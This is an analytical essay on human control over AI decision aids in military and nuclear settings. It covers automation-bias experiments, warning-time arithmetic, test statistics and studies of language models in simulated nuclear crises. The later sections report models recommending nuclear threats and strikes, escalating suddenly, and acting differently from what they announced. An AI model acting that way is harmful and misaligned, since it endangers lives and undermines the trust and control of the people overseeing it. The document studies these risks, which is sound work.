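A NATO research group's working description of human control, reported by Boardman and McNeish in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, is that people can step in knowledgeably, and early enough, to get an effect they want from an AI system or prevent one they don't. Earlier NATO work had divided control into six dimensions: freedom to choose among the possible actions, the means to change the system's behaviour, time to do so, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. Each is a matter of degree, so a person can lose much of their control while still at the desk. Diplomats call this "nominal human control" when someone is there mainly to satisfy a policy or to take the blame.

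Most of this debate began with autonomous weapons. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) extend the demand for meaningful human control to software that only advises. Decision-makers must be in a position to assess whether the system's description of the world is true, form a considered judgment of its recommendation, estimate what would happen if they acted on it, and filter the advice. They think existing international law already implies this requirement, but they want states to write it into a treaty or, failing that, into military manuals.

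### "A person approves every strike"

Officials often answer concerns about targeting software by saying that a human makes the final decision. That statement is supposed to show that people are in control, but it does so only with the help of some further premises:

1. No strike goes ahead unless a person approves it.
2. The proposals that reach this person include the choices that matter.
3. The person can tell a sound proposal from an unsound one.
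4. The person can refuse an unsound proposal in practice.
5. So people control which strikes go ahead.

Requiring a person's approval may not give that person control, even if nobody ever bypasses it, because the software selects what the person reviews. If the software examines 1,000 objects and lists ten as targets, and an officer strikes three off the list, the officer has made ten decisions and the software has made the other 990. Rejecting targets can't add anything the software left out, which in nuclear planning might be the option to wait for another radar reading.

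Selection also affects which evidence an officer sees. The screen may show the image and the score that led the software to nominate a launcher, but not the report that contradicts them, so everything on it supports approval. Amoroso and colleagues relate this to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called "what you see is all there is", the habit of building the best story one can from the information at hand, as if nothing were missing. The recommendation also acts as an anchor, pulling later judgments towards it.

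*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes how a person's job changes when one program merges several steps that each used to involve people. The person at the end can only approve or reject a finished plan. In effect, they are deciding whether to trust the system, which gets harder to judge as the program takes over more steps.

Whether people can refuse in practice depends on their superiors. Amoroso and colleagues cite +972 Magazine reports on Israeli officers who reviewed AI-generated targets in Gaza. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each person marked by a program called Lavender. Another said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) believe that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the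 program's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, the commanders made an important choice when they set those levels, before any reviewer saw a name.

Selecting information for leaders does not by itself remove their control, since they have always depended on selected information. No president reads raw radar data, and human staffs leave out options too. But a leader can ask a staff officer what was left out and why, and several staffs with different habits are unlikely to omit the same thing. A comparable check on software requires someone outside it who can see the material it discarded and has time to look.

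Approval still has some value without this, because an officer who knows the area may notice a hospital on the target list. But the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warns that, because of automation bias, an AI mistake may end in disaster even if a human controls the final launch decision.

### What the person needs

The weak points in the argument suggest that, to decide, a person needs enough time, information that has not passed through the aid, knowledge of the aid's limits, a real option to refuse or wait, and protection from punishment for refusing or waiting.

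Independent information must come from a source other than the aid being checked. If an aid has marked a launcher on a satellite image, a radio intercept that a separate team analysed could be a check on it, but a summary that the same aid wrote is not. The ICRC asks that users be able to cross-check an output against another source. It also thinks that a commander who relies on one system's output alone is unlikely to meet the legal duty to assess all available information before an attack.

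People who know an aid's limits should be able to tell when to believe it as well as when to doubt it. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgment. Specialists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the habit of rejecting a machine's good advice.

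A system's design can also make its state hard to know. Ten sailors died in 2017 when the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore. The Navy blamed the crew and later charged the captain with homicide. According to DiNapoli, the National Transportation Safety Board then found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. Steering control had moved from one station to another, and the sailors were confused about who had it.

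The procedure has to include a real option to wait. If an officer must press either "confirm" or "reject" within a minute, there is no way to answer "I don't know yet." An undecided officer will press one of the two anyway, and the record will show a decision that nobody made.

Penalties distort the choice even when the option exists. Amoroso and colleagues note that an operator who overrides a system will take the blame personally if the override goes wrong, while one who follows bad advice can blame the machine. Suppose the officer thinks the aid is wrong with probability *p*. Let *K* be the blame for overriding good advice and *k* the blame for following bad advice. An officer who cares only about blame will override when

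*p* × *k* > (1 − *p*) × *K*, which means *p* > *K* / (*K* + *k*).

If officers are blamed nine times as much for overriding good advice as for following bad advice, they will stay silent until they are 90% sure that the aid is wrong. An officer who is 60% sure that a missile warning is false would pass it on without comment, although the leader would badly want to hear about that doubt. Commanders can lower the threshold by reducing *K*, for instance by promising that nobody's career will suffer for a reasoned override.

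### How many minutes are left for checking

Amoroso and colleagues put the time from a missile's launch to its impact at less than 30 minutes. Checking has to fit into whatever the other work leaves over. If *T* is the flight time, the minutes left for checking are

*C* = *T* − *D* − *N* − *B* − *E*

where *D* is the time to detect and assess the launch, *N* the time to reach the leader and advisers, *B* the time to brief them and discuss options, and *E* the time to send an order and launch before the incoming missiles land. Only the 30 minutes comes from a source. The other numbers are assumptions that show how the arithmetic works.

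| Step | Minutes without the aid | Minutes with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and assess | 5 | 2 |
| Reach the leader | 5 | 5 |
| Brief and discuss | 6 | 6 |
| Send the order and launch | 8 | 8 |
| Left for checking, out of 30 | 6 | 9 |

An assessment from a learned model may need checks that the old procedure did not. If the aid saves three minutes but these checks take four, the leader has five minutes left for everything else, one fewer than before. In general, an aid that saves *s* minutes and needs *v* extra minutes of verification changes the time available by *s* − *v*.

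Amoroso and colleagues give three reasons to expect *v* to be large. Staff can't tell from a high accuracy rate in testing whether a particular warning is one of the rare errors. Learned models sometimes make mistakes that no person would make, so staff can't rely on their sense of what a plausible error looks like. The model's reasoning is also opaque, which makes it slow to examine. These are reasons to doubt the promise of extra time, but they are not measurements of *v*, which will depend on the aid and the staff.

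A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in about 15 minutes. For the procedure without the aid, *C* would then be 15 − 24, or minus nine minutes. There would be no time to check anything, or even to complete the other steps.

Warning officers can gain time by checking the data while others are still reaching the leader, although the leader then depends on the officers' checks. A country can also gain time by choosing to absorb the attack and retaliate afterwards. It then no longer has to reserve eight minutes for sending the order and launching before the incoming missiles land. The checking time in the first column rises from six minutes to 14, and the impacts, or their absence, will show whether the attack was real. The country risks losing its land-based missiles and its leaders, but it can accept that risk more easily if it has submarines that can survive an attack. Under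 these assumptions, choosing to wait would free more minutes than the software does.

### Petrov's judgment in 1983

The best-known case of a person overruling a nuclear warning took place on 26 September 1983. Lt. Col. Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the satellites' sensors.

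Petrov explained his reasoning in interviews many years later. He expected a real American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He also admitted that he had never been sure.

His reasons came from outside the satellite data. He had an idea of how an enemy would behave, knew the system's weaknesses and had data from a different kind of sensor. Agahi similarly says that AI may be good at detecting a launch, but that judging whether it is a genuine threat takes political and military context that the software may lack. Software might still have helped Petrov. Agahi describes tools that would compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or spot readings that point to a faulty sensor. But a tool that merged satellite and radar data into a single threat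 score could have hidden the disagreement between them.

Petrov's case can't show that people are good at telling false warnings from true ones. No country has suffered a nuclear missile attack, so every warning of one has been false, and an officer who dismissed them all without looking would have been right every time. Petrov's assumption that a real attack would involve many missiles could also fail, since an enemy might begin with a few aimed at command centres. He had no authority to launch anything, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported the warning as real.

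He also did not have all five working conditions. He had little time, and by his own account the army later reprimanded him for failing to fill in the duty log. He still used his judgment, but a procedure should not depend on another officer doing the same.

### Experiments on following AI advice

Controlled experiments have an advantage over a single historical case because the researchers know when the advice is wrong. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, the largest such experiment with a military theme, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of the wings and tail.

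After five practice rounds, each person did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of ten or seven seconds. They gave an answer, usually received advice from what they believed was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep their answer or switch. The researchers described the adviser as either well tested or still in training, and decided at random whether the advice would be right.

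Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. Among those who received AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for people with a moderate amount and 16% for people with the most. Harder rounds raised switching by about three percentage points. Self-confidence reduced switching. People who got every practice round right switched on AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

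Switching shows how much people defer to the machine, but it is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because some of the advice was correct and following it was sensible. The curve still suggests that a little familiarity with AI can make people trust it more than they would with none.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the advice led cadets to switch to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Among only the trials in which the advice was wrong, the predicted rates are 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as sex and practice scores. Cadets also took the adviser's quality into account, switching nearly twice as often for a well-tested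 adviser as for one still in training, while the public switched at nearly the same rate for both.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure may be unreliable because of which trials were counted. The public sample did 7,020 rounds, about 1,580 of them easier rounds with AI advice, and the comparison contains 1,592 trials. It therefore seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice, and who would count as "rejecting" it by keeping their answer.

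Cadets are not experienced officers. The researchers do not claim to have proved that training caused the difference, and the two groups took the test three years apart. The design also could not detect errors of omission, in which a person misses a danger because the machine gave no alert.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an Australian experiment in which 81 trainee officers watched twelve short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops. They controlled a simulated gun and had to decide whether to shoot. Some films carried labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the right nor the wrong labels made a detectable difference. The researchers think the trainees trusted their own eyes. With 81 people, the experiment could have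 missed a modest effect, but the result fits Horowitz and Kahn's finding on self-confidence. Nuclear warning staff can't see the missile themselves, so they have less reason for that kind of confidence.

#### A simulated nuclear warning

The experiment closest to nuclear warning comes from an undergraduate thesis, which Tao summarises in *AI-nuclear integration*. Its 113 participants faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. Each crisis came with 25 warning indicators and a time limit of one minute and 45 seconds. Some participants also saw what they took to be an AI assessment of the same indicators. After each of the first four crises, everyone learned whether North Korea had launched.

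In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the supposed AI gave a 67% chance of a North Korean launch and recommended striking first. Of the people whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4% launched a nuclear attack, compared with 8.8% of those without an AI. The groups were small, so this was about eleven people compared with three.

The thesis had no group that received the same advice from a human, so the participants may have been deferring to expert advice in general. Most of them said they had no significant relevant expertise. Still, everyone who saw the 67% also saw the 25 indicators that contradicted it, and about a third of one group launched anyway.

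#### When advice helps

In other fields, advice often improves decisions. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's help. Across 736 pairs of answers, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Changes from wrong to right outnumbered changes from right to wrong by nearly five to one.

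That is a large benefit, and a commander might reasonably want something similar for routine intelligence work. But the ratio gives every error equal weight. If one harmful change did more than five times as much damage as one helpful change did good, the doctors' result would be a net loss. The same ratio would still be a gain for most intelligence reports, but it might not be for a missile warning, where the harmful change might be belief in an attack that isn't happening.

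No equivalent study of officers using language models seems to have been published. Lushenko's survey experiment from October 2023 comes closest in the seniority of its participants, who were officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. They placed more trust in AI for strategic decisions when its purpose was non-lethal, when people kept a degree of control and when there was international oversight. The experiment measured attitudes, and officers who favour oversight in a survey may still accept a bad recommendation when they are tired.

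### From the laboratory to a nuclear staff

The experiments show that people sometimes follow wrong advice even when they could have known better, but not how often a nuclear staff would. Tao lists reasons why the real effect could be smaller: people may put in more effort when the stakes are enormous, and senior officials may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. The effect could also be larger because stress and time pressure impair thinking, a real aid might weigh thousands of indicators that nobody can review, and staff might have years of good experience with it instead of four practice crises.

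Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Users of a warning aid that has worked for ten years could therefore trust it heavily when it fails.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), based on survey experiments about nuclear use, gives another reason not to apply percentages from one setting to another. Its results depended heavily on context, how people thought and personal differences. A single president could differ from the average respondent by more than any effect in these studies.

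Human judgment without AI isn't safe either. The European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026) cites the Cuban Missile Crisis, when misperception and rigid assumptions brought nuclear-armed states close to catastrophe. Any aid should therefore be compared with the same staff doing the same task without it, a test that only the armed forces can run under realistic conditions.

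### Do the remedies work?

**Training.** Tao's third group saw the AI fail badly in one of the practice crises. Only 9.1% of them launched in the last crisis, about the same as people with no AI, so one bad experience was enough to remove the AI's effect. But they had seen the failure only minutes earlier, and the last crisis contained only a false warning, so nobody knows whether they would also have ignored a correct one. A better exercise would mix correct and false warnings, repeat them over months, and count how often people act on false warnings and ignore correct ones.

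A short introductory course could do harm by making people defer more to AI. In Horowitz and Kahn's data, people with a moderate AI background deferred more than those with the least, and only people who knew a good deal deferred less than that lowest group. Amoroso and colleagues want training to produce "reflective skepticism" as well as familiarity with the procedure. In practice, that means teaching staff the conditions under which their own aid fails.

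**Showing uncertainty.** Showing a model's confidence may make its errors more persuasive instead of helping people discount weak answers. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports an experiment in which people labelled items with various kinds of help from a model. When the model was wrong, people who saw its judgment and confidence did significantly worse than people with no help. For someone who would otherwise be right 80% of the time, this is equivalent to falling to about 74%, or to about 68% when the model's evidence and reasoning were also shown.

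People who saw no judgment from the model did not do significantly worse than those who saw one, although the gap between some of the versions was small. Showing staff the evidence without the model's judgment may be safer. Showing sources also helps. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources made people rely less on a language model's wrong answers and more on its right ones. Explanations of an output raise further problems, which belong in the discussion of transparency.

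Officers can be asked to write down their own assessment before they see the aid's, which gives them a starting point that the aid did not supply. The aircraft studies and the medical one all used this method, and some people still followed wrong advice, so it does not remove the problem. None of these studies compared it with showing the advice first, so we can't determine from them how much it helps. The method also takes time. In the time budget above, a three-minute human assessment would use half of the six minutes available for checking, unless the staff made it while the aid was still running.

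A milder measure is to prompt people to stop and think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several such prompts on people who used AI for writing tasks. Those asked to consider the AI's assumptions judged its output less accurately than those who got no prompt, while those asked "what if" questions did slightly better. Most of the differences in over-reliance were not statistically significant. A plausible prompt can evidently fail, so designers should test each one on the staff who will use it.

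**A second team without the aid** is the remedy with the best logic behind it but the least evidence, since no published experiment seems to have tried it in a nuclear setting. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) offer a way to think about it. They argue that promising a human in the loop gives false security, and that governments should estimate the chance that every safeguard fails at once. As an example target, they suggest keeping the risk of accidental launch below one in 10 million a year.

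Suppose an aid produces a false attack warning once in ten years, and automatic checks and staff each fail to catch one false warning in 100. The chance that a false warning gets through is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 100,000 a year, which is 100 times the suggested limit. If the staff have come to trust the aid and accept 30 false warnings in 100, the chance rises to three in 10,000. A second team that fails to catch one in ten would lower it to three in 100,000.

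These figures are invented, and Saltini and Pan caution that such methods handle human and organisational failures poorly. Multiplying the figures is also valid only if the failures are independent. A second team that receives data the aid has already filtered, or hears the first team's answer before giving its own, would tend to repeat the first team's mistake. *AI In The Line Of Fire* lists groupthink among the pitfalls of using AI in nuclear command, and two teams in one room could easily fall into it.

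The second team also makes it harder to meet the "always" side of the always/never demand. If each team recognises a real attack 95% of the time, and both must agree before an alert goes forward, about 10% of real attacks would fail to produce one, compared with 5% for a single team. Commanders could reduce this risk by reporting any disagreement to the leader, with both teams' reasons, instead of suppressing the alert. They would need to settle and practise this procedure before a crisis, because a leader who first learns during an attack warning that the teams can disagree will have to spend part of those six minutes finding out what that means.

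## Predictability: how far a system's behaviour can be known in advance

Predictability is how far people can know, before they use a system, how it will behave in given conditions. A predictable decision aid may still make mistakes, but its users know roughly how many to expect and in what circumstances. Staff who have six minutes to check a warning cannot examine everything, so they need to know beforehand where their aid tends to go wrong.

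Officials often mention predictability together with several related qualities. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, treats it as one dimension of transparency, alongside reliability, understandability and others. A system can have some of these qualities without the rest:

- Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. A warning program that misses every launch under thick cloud is inaccurate in cloudy weather, but staff who know about the fault can predict it.
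- Reliability is how consistently a system does its job without failing. A radar that breaks down on one day in ten is unreliable, although planners can predict roughly how many days they will lose in a year.
- Determinism means that the same input always gives the same output. An image-recognition model is usually deterministic once its training ends. Engineers still can't say what it will make of a new picture without running it.
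- Understandability is how well a particular person can grasp how a system works and why it gives the outputs it does. After years of use, an operator may be able to predict a model that nobody can explain.

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes technical from operational predictability. Technical predictability is how closely a system's performance in use matches its performance in testing. Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate what the system will do on a particular occasion, which also depends on the surroundings, the enemy and the task.

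Suppose a planning aid works exactly as it did in testing. During a crisis the enemy moves its launchers, and the aid proposes a strike option that nobody on the staff has seen before. The aid is technically predictable, but it is not operationally predictable because the staff did not anticipate the option, and they have only minutes to decide whether it makes sense. Commanders could measure operational predictability in exercises by asking staff to write down what they expect the aid to do, then counting how often they are right.

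UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* noted that it was unclear at the time how to measure or enforce an appropriate level of predictability. Statistics can solve part of the measurement problem, at least for technical predictability.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an aid fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, testers can set this chance at 5%:

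(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

By what statisticians call the rule of three, testers who run 3,000 trials without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 1 in 20 such test campaigns would finish without a failure. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Showing that an aid's failure rate is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. An aid that made ten assessments a day would need more than 800 years of real use to reach that number, so most of the trials would have to be simulated.

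One failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 in 1,000. To support 1 in 1,000 again, testers would need about 4,700 trials in total, with no further failures. If engineers repair the fault, the other 2,999 results no longer describe the current version of the system.

The trials must also be independent. A satellite might record 100 frames of each launch, so 30 launches would give 3,000 frames. If the aid tends to get all the frames of a launch right or all of them wrong, the testers have only 30 trials, and the bound is about 10%.

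Some failure rates are too low to test directly. Saltini and Pan suggest limiting the probability of an accidental launch to one in 10 million per year. Testing a system against that limit would require 30 million simulated years without an accident, so analysts have to combine separate failure rates for each safeguard instead.

### When conditions change

A test result is an average over the conditions the testers included. If *e*(*x*) is the failure rate in condition *x*, and *P*(*x*) is the share of cases with that condition, the overall failure rate is the sum of *P*(*x*) × *e*(*x*) over all conditions. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. It can change the overall failure rate even if the software stays the same, because *P*(*x*) changes.

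For example, suppose an aid fails once in 10,000 assessments when its sensors work normally and once in five when somebody is jamming them. Testers who include no jamming will measure a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If an enemy jams half of the readings in a crisis, the rate becomes

0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.2 ≈ 0.1

or one failure in ten. The rule of three gave no protection against this, because it gives a bound only for the mixture of conditions in the test. More trials of the same kind would have made the testers more confident in the wrong number.

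An enemy can also cause the shift deliberately. If it learns that jamming confuses the aid, it has a reason to jam. Geopolitical Hub's *Black Box paradox* describes AI systems that are predictable in simulated operations but give unexpected results in the field, where they meet deception, unanticipated inputs and changing surroundings.

A good service record cannot replace tests under these conditions. Ten quiet years at ten assessments a day, all without an error, would give 36,500 results and an upper bound on the error rate of about 1 in 12,000, but that bound would apply only to quiet years.

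Real crises have supplied almost no data. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) gives four examples of states "edging toward the brink": Berlin in 1961, Cuba in 1962, Russia's war on Ukraine in 2022 and the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025. The list isn't meant to be complete, but even if an aid had performed perfectly in 40 such crises, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be about 7% per crisis. The crises also involved different countries, weapons and sensors, so an aid's success in one would be weak evidence that it would succeed in another.

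Testers can write thousands of imaginary crises, but expert judgment can't supply agreed answers against which to check a decision aid's forecasts. Carnegie Endowment (2025) researchers asked subject specialists and skilled forecasters to estimate the chance of escalation in hypothetical crises. They cite earlier evidence that expert forecasters disagreed considerably about whether a given scenario would "go nuclear".

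### Why most alarms would be false

Even an aid with a known and stable error rate can mislead people, because nuclear attacks are rare. In a hypothetical example, an aid makes ten assessments a day, or 3,650 a year. When there is no attack, it gives a false alarm once in 10,000 assessments. The chance of a real attack in any year is 0.1%, and the aid detects 99% of attacks.

The expected number of false alarms is 3,650 × 0.0001, or 0.365 a year, which is about one every three years. The expected number of real alarms is 0.001 × 0.99, or 0.00099 a year, which is about one in a thousand years. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

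0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.365) ≈ 0.0027

or about 0.3%. Only one alarm in 370 would be real, although the aid gives the right answer in 99.99% of its assessments. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the 99.99%, and an officer who read the advertisement might conclude that an alarm was almost certainly real.

The results depend heavily on the false-alarm rate and the chance of attack, but hardly at all on the detection rate. The crisis in this table lasts ten days, with 100 assessments and a 5% chance of attack.

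| Situation | Expected real alarms | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 0.00099 | 0.365 | 0.3% |
| Ordinary year, every attack detected | 0.001 | 0.365 | 0.3% |
| Ordinary year, one false alarm in a million assessments | 0.00099 | 0.00365 | 21% |
| Crisis, one false alarm in 10,000 assessments | 0.0495 | 0.01 | 83% |
| Crisis, one false alarm in 100 assessments | 0.0495 | 1 | 5% |

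In an ordinary year, the chance that any one assessment coincides with an attack is about 1 in 3.65 million. An alarm raises that chance nearly 10,000-fold, which is enough to justify alerting more people and checking other sensors, but the chance is still far too low to justify a launch. A second warning source could remove most of the false alarms if it were independent of the first.

The two crisis rows are more worrying. An officer who relied on the peacetime false-alarm rate would think an alarm was 83% likely to be real. If jamming, damaged sensors or unusual military activity had raised the rate to 1 in 100, the correct probability would be 5%. Testers have the least evidence about the false-alarm rate in a crisis, which is the rate that matters most to the leader.

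### Language models in simulated crises

Unlike a missile warning, which is either right or wrong, advice about how to respond to a crisis usually has no agreed right answer. Researchers have therefore put language models into simulated crises to see what responses they produce and how much those responses vary.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models that are now several generations old: GPT-4, an earlier version of GPT-4 without safety training, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In each simulation, one model played all eight imaginary nations for 14 turns, each representing a day. The simulations started from a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack. On each turn, the nations could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade agreements to nuclear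 strikes. In every simulation, GPT-3.5 described the consequences. The prompts did not reveal that the world was simulated.

All five models escalated in some form, and most did so even when the scenario began calmly. They tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was often sudden and hard to predict. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare outliers in most of the models. Testers could therefore run hundreds of simulations and still miss such actions.

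*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two other studies from 2024 that examined how stable models' choices were. Shrivastava and colleagues found that models changed their decisions in a military crisis when the researchers reworded the prompt or ran it again. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a game about a conflict between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' responses changed when the scenario did.

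#### Payne's tournament

Payne (2026) tested newer models on longer crises in *AI Arms and Influence*, the King's College London preprint behind the headlines about chatbots and nuclear threats. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers that loosely resembled the Cold War superpowers. Each model played each rival six times and itself once.

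On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The player who took the more forceful action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. If a player chose a nuclear-level action, including a threat, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more severe. This represented an accident, which the opponent could not tell from a deliberate act.

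At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning those for limited military targets, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception must have been a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Players threatened strategic nuclear attacks, meaning attacks on major cities, in 76% of the games. Three players reached full strategic nuclear war. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice imposed it on GPT-5.2, which had chosen something slightly less extreme. No player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

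Payne's count of strategic wars includes accidents, so his count of tactical strikes may include them too. A one-step accident was enough to turn a nuclear threat into a limited nuclear strike.

The most important finding for predictability is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all of its games with a deadline but in only 17% of its games without one. Of the 21 games, twelve had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns and nine had none. GPT-5.2 won 75% of its games with a deadline and none of its others. A tester who had tried only games without a deadline would have called the model restrained, and its opponents also misjudged it. In one game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it announced just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign.

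However, the deadline may not have caused all of the difference, because the games with deadlines also had different scenarios from those without. In one, both players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another included the statement that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

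#### Changing the language or the question

Much smaller changes, such as the language of the prompt, can also affect a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the same decision in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with a country that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory in every version. In one version, the nuclear-armed country was certain to win even without launching.

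In that version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese runs. Gemini Pro 3.1 recommended launching in 53% of the English runs and 13% of the Japanese runs, but in all of the French and Portuguese runs. Five of the other models recommended launching in most runs whatever the language.

Touchent then added a sentence to Claude Sonnet's prompt specifying the language in which to reason. Telling the model to reason in English, which it was presumably doing already, raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%, though a programmer might regard such a change as harmless. When the same English prompt instead told it to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%.

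Each of these rates comes from only 30 runs. By the rule of three, no launches in 30 runs is compatible with a true launch rate of up to about 10%, so Touchent's zeros do not show that Japanese prompts are safe.

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, ran the largest test. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight models, with the answer options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

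For escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of either conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22%. Jensen and colleagues also found:

- All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time. The figure was 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.
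- For 24% of the escalation prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.
- The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States.
- Sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by up to eight percentage points. The increase was statistically significant for three of the eight models.

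The difference between countries may be reasonable, since their nuclear doctrines differ, but the disagreement between identical runs is harder to defend. If an aid recommends a nuclear threat at 10:00 and economic sanctions at 10:01, with no new information, the staff learn little from either answer. If they ask only once, they may not notice the inconsistency.

Five identical answers would be weak evidence that a model is predictable, because a model that gave a different answer up to 45% of the time would still have at least a 5% chance of giving the same answer in all five runs. Engineers can make a model more deterministic by reducing the randomness in its choice of words. Its answers would then repeat more often, but they could still change when an officer phrases the question differently.

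A model can also be consistent without being restrained. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation but recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

### Do the games exaggerate the danger?

A high rate of nuclear use in these games might show only that the models were playing to win under the rules they were given. In Payne's game, the more forceful player gained territory, and no player had to face a grieving population or an election. Touchent's models were told to win and had a launch button that guaranteed victory.

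League and Dawson's game supports this objection. They ran it three ways. In the version where the two AI players set their own goals, the countries carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The researchers then gave one country new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players still backed down. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that country to settle the border dispute on its own terms.

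League and Dawson suggest that the objective drives escalation more than the model's own disposition does. But they ran each version only a few times. Unlike Payne's game, theirs also let players describe their own moves and set their own goals, and League and Dawson do not know which of these differences mattered.

Jensen and colleagues' results also seem to favour the objection, because their questions awarded no territory and nuclear use was rare, appearing in under 2% of individual answers. However, Payne's 95% is the share of games in which either player used a nuclear weapon at least once. Those games averaged almost 16 turns with two players, or about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. The two results still differ, but by much less than they first appear to.

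Payne defends his design by arguing that the models behaved very differently from one another under the same rules, which the rules alone can't explain. Each model also kept its distinctive style when it changed sides. This is a good reply to the claim that the Cold War setting dictated the results, but a weaker one to the claim that the scoring raised escalation for every model.

The simulations are poor forecasts of how often AI would lead to nuclear war, because the AI in them is a player, whereas with a decision aid a person decides whether to act on the advice. But Rivera and colleagues warned that people who came to depend on such advice might follow it with little thought, and the experiments on automation bias give some support to this concern.

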